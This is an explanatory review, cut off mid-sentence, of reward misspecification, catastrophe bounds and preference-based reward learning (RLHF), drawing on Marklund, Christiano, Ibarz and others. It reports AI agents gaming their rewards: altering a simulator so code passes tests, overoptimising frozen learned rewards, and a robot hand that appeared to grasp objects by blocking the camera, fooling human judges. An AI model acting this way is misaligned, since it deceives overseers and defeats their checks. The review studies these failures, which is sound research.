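*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a designer who knows a proxy is hackable still doesn't know whether the agent will do more harm than good. It proposes a scale for measuring the harm. The top of the scale is the baseline value, V∅, which is how good the future would be for the designer if nobody deployed the agent. Outcomes below V∅ are harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

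At the bottom is the orthogonal value, V⊥. This is the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, the future comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description in a programming language, chosen independently of the true reward. For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

In a small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves a value of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic, because it has lost at least half of the difference between the two.

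Marklund and colleagues illustrate the scale with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. In their example, someone has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. Rearranging the blocks at random would almost certainly leave no buildings or parks, and that loss is the drop from baseline to orthogonal value. The worst case would be even lower, and for a designer with a phobia of spiders it might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. Marklund and colleagues put the bottom of their scale at orthogonal value instead of the worst case because people usually worry that AI will destroy things as a side effect of some other goal, not that it will set out to do the opposite of what they want.

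### How many bits a safe objective needs

Earlier in 2026, the same three researchers proved a theorem about how much information an objective must contain to avoid a catastrophe. It covers objectives that score only outcomes, where an outcome is everything the agent observes from deployment onwards. The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance, and that the agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

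For example, an agent that writes software for an electricity grid might be scored on how few outages occur. Some outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent could reduce the count by loosening the thresholds and alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. A designer who thinks of these tricks can rule them out, but there may be far too many others to list.

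The theorem uses two baselines. The higher one, V₀, is the value of the best uninformed policy, meaning the best that anyone could choose without learning more about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy might do very little, and so leave intact most of what people have built. The lower one, V̄, is the value achieved by a capable agent with an uninformed reward, which contains no information about what the designer wants. Catastrophe begins at a threshold V† between the two. If the agent's average performance is at least V†, then

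I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the lower baseline. The maximum possible value is 1.

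A simplified case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose that one outcome in every 1,000 is safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent finds the right group and brings about the outcome with the highest score in it. To be safe half the time, the proxy must give the top score to a safe outcome in about half of the groups. Chance alone would achieve this in one group out of 1,000. The improvement takes at least 4 bits per group, or 4 million bits altogether. (The σ̄ term isn't needed in this simple case.)

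The designer in effect writes a contingency plan, with a good outcome for each set of circumstances. Marklund and colleagues suggested that describing a single outcome for a real coding agent might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate is far more speculative than the theorem. The 4 million bits in the simplified case would fit in a half-megabyte file, so the bound can be trivial or prohibitive depending on numbers nobody has measured.

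The bound applies to learned rewards as well as handwritten ones, because mutual information measures everything the proxy reflects about the true reward, however that information got there. The theorem therefore supports the claim that capable agents need more carefully specified objectives, but it also limits how much preference learning can help. A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, so 4 million bits would take at least 4 million choices if choices were the only source of information. Some of the bits could come from other sources, such as a language model's training text. Asking people to choose may take much less effort than writing code to supply the same bits, but it doesn't reduce the number required.

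### Why a weaker agent can do better

The same researchers also showed that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. They started with P₀, which chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, and had the agent choose a new distribution P to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Ziegler and colleagues used the same kind of penalty for language models, with 1/β in place of λ. A small λ keeps the agent close to its starting policies. There is some proxy and some λ for which the agent does better than V₀, however few bits the designer can supply. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may really be better than others.

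The proof adds random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. As λ rises from zero, the true value initially grows at a rate of

k × (average variance of true value among the starting policies)

where k is the scale of the copy. If two equally likely starting policies have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With k at 0.1, the true value grows by about 0.001 for each unit of λ at first. The gain is real but tiny, and the theorem doesn't tell the designer when to stop.

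### How realistic the assumptions are

The most doubtful assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning one gives no information about the others. Real preferences have patterns, such as a dislike of broken plates that applies across many different futures and that a designer can state in a few words. Marklund and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. But the groups' rewards are still independent, so this version doesn't allow for a rule such as "fewer broken plates is better", which ranks many groups at once. If a modest number of rules captured most of what people care about, a safe objective might need far fewer bits.

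The theorem also assumes that most outcomes are bad. In the simplified case, only one in 1,000 was safe. If 40% were safe, the proxy would need 0.03 bits per group instead of 4, and the bound would be about 30,000 bits. The Minecraft example makes the assumption plausible for a random arrangement of the world, but a capable agent with a flawed reward wouldn't necessarily produce anything like one.

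An early version of Marklund and colleagues' work on the theorem defined the lower baseline as what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. In their later paper on catastrophic performance, they call this "problematic". The definition makes sense only if such an agent would do great damage, which isn't obvious. The orthogonal value avoids this problem because it describes a bad future without referring to an agent. It is a better measure of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that a misspecified reward would cause one.

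Another assumption is that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are desirable. This is unrealistic for a weak agent, because it can reach only futures that resemble the present, which people have already shaped to suit themselves. The assumption is more plausible for an agent powerful enough to remake its surroundings.

The agent in the theorem also optimises perfectly, but developers train real agents for a limited time and usually deploy them with fixed parameters. Once deployed, these agents may not pursue any outcome-based objective. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when such agents are safe. More capable agents may come closer to perfect optimisation, so imperfect optimisation is less reassuring about future agents than about current ones.

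### Ways around the proofs

The proofs about omitted attributes and information assume a fixed objective, so an obvious response is to keep revising it. In the budget example, a designer who starts with x = 20 and y = 80 could reward x until the two are equal and then stop the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalised this method by having the designer reward, at each revision, the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. The true value is then guaranteed to rise if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If the agent might destroy unlimited amounts of something valuable for a tiny gain, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

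People's choices are well suited to this kind of revision. A person who sees that y is running out can choose the behaviour that preserves it, even if nobody thought to include y in the original reward. But the person has to notice the change, which may be hard if y is something like community well-being.

Another remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything that its reward doesn't include. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, if the proxy values the included attributes correctly. But if x and y start at 50 each, the whole budget is already in use, so the agent can do nothing. The designer would also have to define "anything else" for a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that combining this restriction with regular revisions can, in theory, lead to the best possible state. Each revision would let the agent trade only the attribute that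 currently matters most against the one that matters least.

Designers can also judge actions instead of outcomes. The grid agent could lose points for editing its simulator, regardless of how many outages followed. The information theorem doesn't cover such objectives, and the designer doesn't need to predict all of the edit's consequences. This works best for actions people already know are dangerous. A list of forbidden actions can have gaps, as a list of desirable outcomes can, and a series of acceptable actions may still add up to an unacceptable result.

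Finally, designers can keep the policy close to human behaviour, which reflects a lot about what people want. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers as one alternative to ordinary reward maximisation. A quantilizer chooses at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the actions that a trusted policy might take. If people would cause a certain accident once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that used the top 10% of their actions would cause it at most once in 100,000, however bad the proxy is.

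RLHF usually measures how close the new policy is to the reference policy by comparing the probabilities of their actions, but small differences in action can add up, as when a car steers slightly too far left every second and ends up in a ditch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends instead comparing how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there, and replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare behaviour more steeply. If the reference policy does something 0.1% of the time and the new policy's rate rises from 1% to 10%, the KL divergence grows about 26-fold and the chi-squared divergence about 120-fold. A steeper penalty protects better against strange and harmful behaviour, but it also discourages good solutions that people would rarely think of, which are part of the reason for building a more capable agent.

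## Experiments in games and simulated robots where the true reward is known

### Hiding the reward

Experiments with a hidden true reward can measure how many choices an ordinary task takes and how well an agent trained on them does the task, which the proofs don't show. Researchers usually start with a task that already has a reward function. They train one agent on choices, without letting it see the function, and another on the function itself for comparison. If the agent trained on the function earns 1,000 points and the one trained on choices earns 900, the choices conveyed most of what mattered.

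Hiding the true reward from the agent takes some care. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in Atari video games, and the speedometer in a racing game. They also stopped episodes from ending when a simulated robot fell over, since an early ending could have taught the agent that falling was bad. Instead, they added a penalty for falling to the true reward, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from choices. They removed the penalties for large torques, because a person watching a clip can't see torque. This made the test easier than many practical tasks, in which some of what matters is invisible.

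People are slow and expensive, so many experiments use a simulated chooser. Most robotics experiments still do, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). The simplest simulated chooser adds up the true reward in each clip and always picks the clip with the larger sum. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, called this unrealistic and built choosers that behave more like people. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, and another follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often errs when two clips have similar total rewards. Others declare ties or refuse to judge two very poor clips. A short-sighted one discounts each reward by 10% for every step before the end of the clip, so a reward ten steps from the end counts about a third as much as the same reward at the end.

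Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with these simulated choosers on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did badly when some were wrong. On a four-legged robot, allowing ties or skipped questions worked better than forcing a choice every time. All of these choosers start from the true reward and then distort it, so they don't reproduce the mistakes people sometimes make by misunderstanding the task or misreading the picture.

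### From a dozen answers to several thousand

The first experiments were small and used simulated choosers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where an expert can recognise good behaviour in the swarm but can't write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. Their program showed one behaviour at a time and asked whether it was better than the best so far. In simulations of an underpowered car on a hill and of cancer drug doses, about 15 answers were enough to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. The cancer problem also shows why researchers wanted to avoid assigning numerical rewards. An earlier reward function for it had set the death of a patient at −60, and it is hard to say why that is better than −50 or −500. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference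 Queries*, asked about short clips instead of whole trajectories, and selected the pairs whose answers would most change the program's estimate of the right policy. For the car on the hill, 50 selected questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, though selection made little difference in two of their four tasks.

Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks, robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games that the agent sees only as images. Their system collects choices, refits the learned reward and trains the policy in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while people answer. People judge less than 1% of what the agent does.

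The learned reward is the average of several networks, usually three. Each is fitted to a different random resample of the choices, so their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little. To choose the next comparisons, the program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and keeps the ones on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks put the chance that a person prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the program will probably select that pair. It is less likely to select a pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. This selection was less useful than it sounds, and in some tasks random pairs worked better.

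Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds by timing people, who took three to five seconds on average to answer a question. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, and beyond a certain length, the time they took increased with the length of the clip. The robots needed many more comparisons to learn as well from single frames as from clips.

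Most of the people making the choices were contractors who knew nothing about the method, but they had written instructions. For a one-legged hopping robot, the instructions were to favor movement to the right and use height to break ties. For the Atari games, the contractors played for five minutes before judging. The experiments therefore tested whether choices can convey a goal that someone has already put into words. It may be harder to find out what people want when nobody has described it.

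### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks, including running, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 choices, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight, though their progress was less steady. Depending on the task, each choice by a person was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one, except with a robot called Ant, where people's choices were more useful. Each result with people came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

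The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 choices from people. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated choices were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents trained on simulated choices eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, although they improved substantially. People's choices usually gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of simulated choices. In Q\*bert, however, agents trained on people's choices couldn't finish the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are too confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on people's choices did better than an agent trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm.

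These tasks all had reward functions already, but Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours that had none. In less than an hour and with 900 choices, the hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. Another learned to move forward on one leg from 800 choices. In Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 choices to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these choices themselves and judged the results by eye.

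For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. It multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that depended on height and other measurements. The robot did flip, but the team found the result much less elegant than the flip learned from choices, which had taken less than half as much human time. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) similarly reported that people's choices led to more desirable behaviour than an engineered reward that an agent had exploited. Both comparisons are evidence that learning from choices helps, but in each case the judges had developed the method themselves.

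The 900 choices also contain at most 900 bits, far fewer than the 4 million in Marklund and colleagues' simplified case. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because a simulated robot with three joints has few ways to cause a catastrophe and the researchers could watch everything it did.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

People can judge a backflip but would struggle to demonstrate one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how far judging can replace demonstrating in nine Atari games. The experiments used up to 6,800 choices for each agent, most of them simulated, and recordings of an expert game tester. The program selected clips at random because selecting them by disagreement had brought no improvement.

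Agents that only imitated the tester did badly in most games, and agents that also learned from choices did better in every game except Private Eye. Agents that learned from choices alone made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and an agent that moves at random almost never finds one. A person can prefer a good move only if the agent makes it. Demonstrations show the agent where to find rewards, and they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

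The table shows average scores for agents that started from demonstrations and then learned from either simulated choices or the true reward. Some of the simulated choices were generated automatically by preferring the tester's clips to the agent's.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
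| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on a learned reward beat the tester's average score in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, which would be difficult to do by imitation alone. They also beat agents trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, even though the choices covered less than 1% of their experience.

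Seaquest was the worst failure. The player commands a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers, who are worth a lot of points if the submarine brings them to the surface. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the penalty for running out of air was too small to outweigh the extra time for shooting. The choices also did not show how valuable the divers were. If one clip earns 10 points, a simulated chooser gives the same answer whether the other earns 11 or 100. Because this chooser never makes a mistake, the Bradley–Terry model cannot infer the size of the gap from how consistently it chooses. The program can learn the difference only from chains of comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

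### Comparisons instead of scores

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them, especially in the robotics tasks and for new behaviours such as the backflip. They reported this from experience and did not measure it.

One experiment tested whether a network learns better from comparisons between clips or from numerical scores. For the scores, a program supplied the exact total reward for each clip, and the network learned to predict that number instead of a choice. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact totals were hard to fit. Neither kind of data was consistently better in the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign. Since the scores contained no human error, the result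 is evidence that comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from, but it doesn't show whether people give comparisons more reliably than scores.

### When a learned reward teaches better than the original

Learned rewards sometimes guided agents better than the true reward did. In the robotics tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated choices did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gives points for whatever usually comes before a success, so the agent gets useful signals earlier.

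People's choices can guide an agent towards behaviour that helps it learn. The instructions for Ant asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped it learn to walk. The original reward also included a handwritten bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but people tended to reward any progress towards the car in front.

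Ibarz and colleagues found that such hints can also do harm. People's choices worked better than simulated ones only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. This resembles the CoastRunners failure, in which the agent pursued points meant to help it along as a goal in themselves.

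Accidental errors explain part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge. People chose wrongly in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and when Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to simulated choices, performance fell sharply in that game but hardly changed in most others. The rest of the shortfall is harder to interpret, because someone who wants the character to stay alive has a different goal from the game's designers. An agent that serves this goal will seem to fail if it is judged only by the game score. But the trained agent's character stood around doing nothing, which nobody wanted.

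### What happens when people stop choosing

In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues used only choices collected at the beginning of training. The learned reward captured only part of the true reward, and maximising it sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An agent early in training loses many points and wins few, so the clips probably contained little from which the network could learn the value of winning.

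Collecting enough choices first and then stopping does not reliably solve the problem. Ibarz and colleagues took the learned rewards from their most successful agents, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents should have had an easier task, because these rewards came from thousands of choices made throughout the original training. None did significantly better than the originals, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. Later researchers measured this pattern, called overoptimisation, in more detail.

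The frozen rewards had worked for the original agents because people kept comparing clips of those agents' latest behaviour. A new agent can learn differently and reach behaviour that nobody has compared. When people keep making choices during training, they can mark down an exploit as soon as it appears regularly in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance with continued feedback, but found persistent reward hacking only when the reward was frozen.

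A learned reward can thus fail in the same way as a handwritten one. Much of its advantage in these games came from constant updates, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose for incomplete rewards.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

Further choices can correct an agent's behaviour only if the people choosing can see the problem. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the people judging the clips, and more choices from the same camera angle would have reinforced the behaviour. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

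A simulated chooser would not have made this mistake, because it computes its answers from the true reward, not the picture. Experiments with simulated choosers can therefore show that a method learns well from correct or randomly corrupted answers, but they won't reveal when an agent learns to look good to people. Someone eventually noticed that the hand was empty, but a similar trick would be harder to notice in a task that people can't easily check.

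### Getting more from each choice

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that there was already little to gain from reducing the number of choices. But choices are more expensive when they require an expert, such as a doctor, and an hour of comparisons is a long time for people who want to teach their own robot.

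Lee, Smith and Abbeel's PEBBLE method reduces wasted effort at the start of training, when an agent acts at random and its clips are hard to judge. Before people compare any clips, the agent practises reaching states unlike those it has already visited, which gives them more varied behaviour to compare. Whenever the learned reward changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all of the agent's past experience so that the agent can learn from it again. In the *B-Pref* tests, PEBBLE beat an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method in most tasks.

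In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues let people compare groups of clips. Their interface places similar behaviours together, and one judgement between two groups produces several pairwise choices. They used it to teach the hopping robot a double backflip from 1,032 choices in 34 minutes. In simulations of six tasks with 400 comparisons each, agents trained this way earned on average 69% more reward than those trained on ordinary pairs, after adjusting for the tasks' different scales.

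The 69% figure probably overstates the benefit for real users. The simulated user found useful groups by looking up the true reward of each behaviour, which a person can only estimate by eye. The group comparisons also produced more pairwise choices, about 690 against 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave both methods the same number of choices, the advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The gain in speed is more dependable. In a separate test with experts, the interface collected 87% more choices than ordinary comparisons.

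Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), each simulated choice came with the feature that explained it. After 6,000 such choices on three robot-arm tasks, the learned reward transferred to a new task better than those of two rival methods, without any further choices. Collecting more choices doesn't always help by itself. *PAWS* (2026) reports that an older method, DPPO, had an average success rate on ten robot-arm tasks of 13% with 50 choices and 14% with 500.

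Practice on physical robots can be as scarce as human attention. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses people's choices to avoid designing a detailed reward from camera images. It notes that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, needs too much practice for a real robot, so it uses algorithms that can reuse old experience instead.

Some recent methods need only a few choices. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot identifies which features of a task its earlier lessons left unclear, asks about those features and tells the person what to look for. In simulations with few questions, targeting questions this way improved results by up to 30.8% over standard question selection. In a study with people, both the targeting and the explanations helped the robot recover the intended reward. *CRED* (2026) collected six choices per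 task from each participant, then ran the resulting rewards on physical robots. Participants found its questions easier to evaluate than those of the comparison methods.

Six choices between two options can distinguish at most 64 possible rewards, so most of the specification must come from elsewhere, such as the designers' decision about which features the reward can include. A method like this saves a lot of effort when the designers have listed the right features, but six choices can't reveal a feature they left out.

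## What can be proved about the information in pairwise choices

The experiments with hidden rewards show what can be learned in practice from hundreds or thousands of choices, and theorists have asked what an unlimited number would reveal. A reward is identifiable from some kind of data if enough of that data would rule out every other reward. The proofs usually assume that people judge each pair honestly, as many times as needed, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the rewards summed over each segment. In fact, people may judge segments by something other than summed reward. If several rewards fit equally well even under these assumptions, more choices of the same kind won't distinguish them.

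### Levels and sizes

Running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards turns choices into differences in score. If people choose A over B with probability p, then

R(A) − R(B) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The formula gives only the difference between two scores, so their absolute level remains unknown, as before. For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt include a separate unknown constant. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

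The size of the difference in value between two options can be inferred only from how inconsistently people choose between them, so the choices of an error-free chooser, like the simulated one in Seaquest, show only which option it prefers. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose people always prefer outcome A to B and B to C. Values of 10, 9 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 10, 1 and 0. A robot must choose between a route that certainly leads to B and one that leads to A or C with equal probability. The uncertain route is worth 5 on average in both cases, so the robot should avoid it if B is worth 9 and take it if B is worth 1.

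In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function. They proved that choices with Bradley–Terry noise are strictly more informative than choices without errors. Error-free choices can still reveal something about how much people value each option. If people prefer washing two plates to washing one pan, they value washing the pan at less than twice washing one plate. Choices between lotteries can also help, because someone who prefers B to a coin toss between A and C values B at more than the average of A and C.

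We can infer the sizes of reward differences from the noise in people's choices only if we know what that noise is like. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time and the fitting program doesn't allow for it. The program will then estimate a true difference of 4 as 2.6, and a true difference of 1 as 0.9. The ratio between the two will be wrong in the learned reward, however many choices people make.

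### Different rewards with the same best policy

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. The table gives some of Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data.

| Data | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices between segments of any length | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |
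| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential that is equal at all starting points; rewards for unreachable events | Yes |
| Error-free choices between segments | The scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order | Not always |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The scale; the same shaping; rewards for unreachable events | Yes |
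| The policy of an expert who makes small mistakes more often than large ones | Shaping with any potential; how a reward is split among an action's possible results | Yes |

The first row can determine the level because it assumes that people can also compare a segment with an empty one, which shows whether the segment is better than nothing. Clips of equal length don't provide this zero point, so comparing them leaves the level open.

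Shaping with a potential is harmless for the reason given in the discussion of CoastRunners. For example, one reward might give a robot 10 points for putting a plate in the sink. Another might give it 4 points for picking up the plate, subtract them if the robot puts the plate down elsewhere, and give 6 more for putting it in the sink. Without discounting, any run that ends with the plate put down has the same total under both rewards. Choices between such runs can't distinguish the two rewards, but the same policy is best under both.

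The last row becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a robot can toss a cup onto a carpet, where it breaks half the time, and an expert's behaviour shows that tossing is worth 1 on average. That fits a reward of 2 for an intact cup and 0 for a broken one, but it also fits the reverse. On a tiled floor, where the cup breaks 90% of the time, tossing is worth 0.2 under the first reward and 1.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that errors of this kind can be arbitrarily large wherever the new environment behaves differently. Asking people to choose between an intact cup and a broken one would show which reward is right, so choices have an advantage over demonstrations here. But they still give no information about events that were impossible in the old environment and have become possible in the new one.

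### When no scores fit the choices

These results assume that some true reward produced the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded choices instead. For any two answers to a prompt, the data contain a preference probability, which is the share of their comparisons that the first answer won. Bradley–Terry scores can represent these probabilities only if each answer y has a positive number h(y) for which

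(probability that y beats y′) / (probability that y′ beats y) = h(y) / h(y′)

The score is then the logarithm of h. The condition means that odds must multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. If people are instead evenly split between A and C, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

A program will still produce scores in that case. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with enough data, it finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the recorded probabilities. They measured closeness by the KL divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often people compared them, so the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are equal and predict an even split for every pair. If the developer never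 asks people to compare A with C, the scores predict that people will choose A over C 90% of the time, although they actually choose C 75% of the time.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with 16 items. They estimated scores from two datasets, one that satisfied the condition and one that broke it, designed to have the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the estimates were close to those scores in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. More data would reduce the error from chance, but not the error from using the wrong model.

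The condition always holds if the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources. The score of an answer is then

r(x, y) = ln[share of y among chosen answers / share of y among rejected answers]

An answer that makes up 3% of the chosen answers and 1% of the rejected ones scores ln 3, or about 1.1. A developer can produce such data by using one program to write good answers and another to write bad ones. But the score measures how typical an answer is of the good source, which may have little to do with how strongly anyone prefers it. If someone creates each chosen answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and the model may not fit.

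### Margin and connectivity

Even when scores fit people's choices, some datasets let us estimate those scores from far fewer comparisons than others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two causes. One is the margin, the true difference in score between two answers. If the margin is 2, an error of 1 in the estimated difference leaves the order correct, but if it is 0.5, the same error can reverse the order.

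Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the options to one another. Suppose people compare only A with B and C with D. Unlimited choices might show that A is 2 points above B and C is 1 point above D. Scores of 2, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D would fit, but so would 2, 0, 101 and 100. The connectivity is zero, so the data can't show whether A is better than C.

Comparing an item from one pair with an item from the other, such as B with C, is enough to join the two pairs. But if only 1% of comparisons link the pairs, the connectivity is about 67 times lower than if people compare all six possible pairs equally often. The upper bound on the average squared error in the score differences is inversely proportional to connectivity, so a barely linked dataset may need far more comparisons.

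A learned reward can also relate options through features they share. If A, B, C and D are attempts to clear a table that differ only in how many plates the robot breaks, choices between A and B show how much people mind a broken plate, and the reward can then rank all four. This works only if the designers are right that nothing else matters.

Pukdee and colleagues also fitted simple rewards to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The reward trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. Of the other three datasets, SHP had the smallest margins but by far the highest connectivity to the test pairs, and its reward scored 78%. Rewards trained on the remaining two, which contain many comparisons about safety, scored 74% and 75%. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity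 from that of their other differences, and the test labels came from another reward model.

Developers often build pairs by sampling N answers and pairing the best with either the worst or a random one of the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) found that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because nearly all the chosen answers come from the top of the range. They recommend a large N when judgements are scarce and a smaller one when judgements are easy to obtain.

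Their formulas also show how little the size of a learned difference may mean. When the rejected answer is a separate random draw and each answer is rare, the difference between an answer better than 90% of the others and one better than 50% is

(N − 1) × ln(0.9 / 0.5)

For the same two answers, the score difference is 1.8 when N = 4 and 8.8 when N = 16. If the rejected answer comes from the same batch as the chosen one, the better answer wins every comparison. Nothing in the data then limits the score difference, and the program can keep improving its fit by making the scores more extreme.

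### Pairs, triples and thresholds

Some facts about people's values, such as how many people like each option best, can't always be learned from pairwise choices. Suppose people's values for three summaries are equal on average and vary equally from person to person. If the values vary independently, each summary is the favourite of a third of people. If two of the summaries are nearly identical, anyone who likes one will like the other, so the third is the favourite of about half of people and the two similar ones share the other half. In both cases, every pair splits 50–50.

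Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, proved that this is a general problem. If values follow a joint normal distribution and there are three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations always give exactly the same pairwise probabilities. Asking people to pick the best of three is enough to recover both, apart from the overall level and scale. Bradley–Terry avoids the problem by assuming no correlations, but a developer needs the correlations to predict from a person's choices what else they would like.

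A developer who collects longer rankings and then splits them into pairs discards the information about correlations. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that OpenAI split rankings this way for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They proved that if the standard model is correct, the pairs still recover the scores, though less efficiently than whole rankings do.

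A related result concerns rewards that have a spread as well as an average. In Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, each answer's value has a mean r and a standard deviation s, as in Thurstone's model, and

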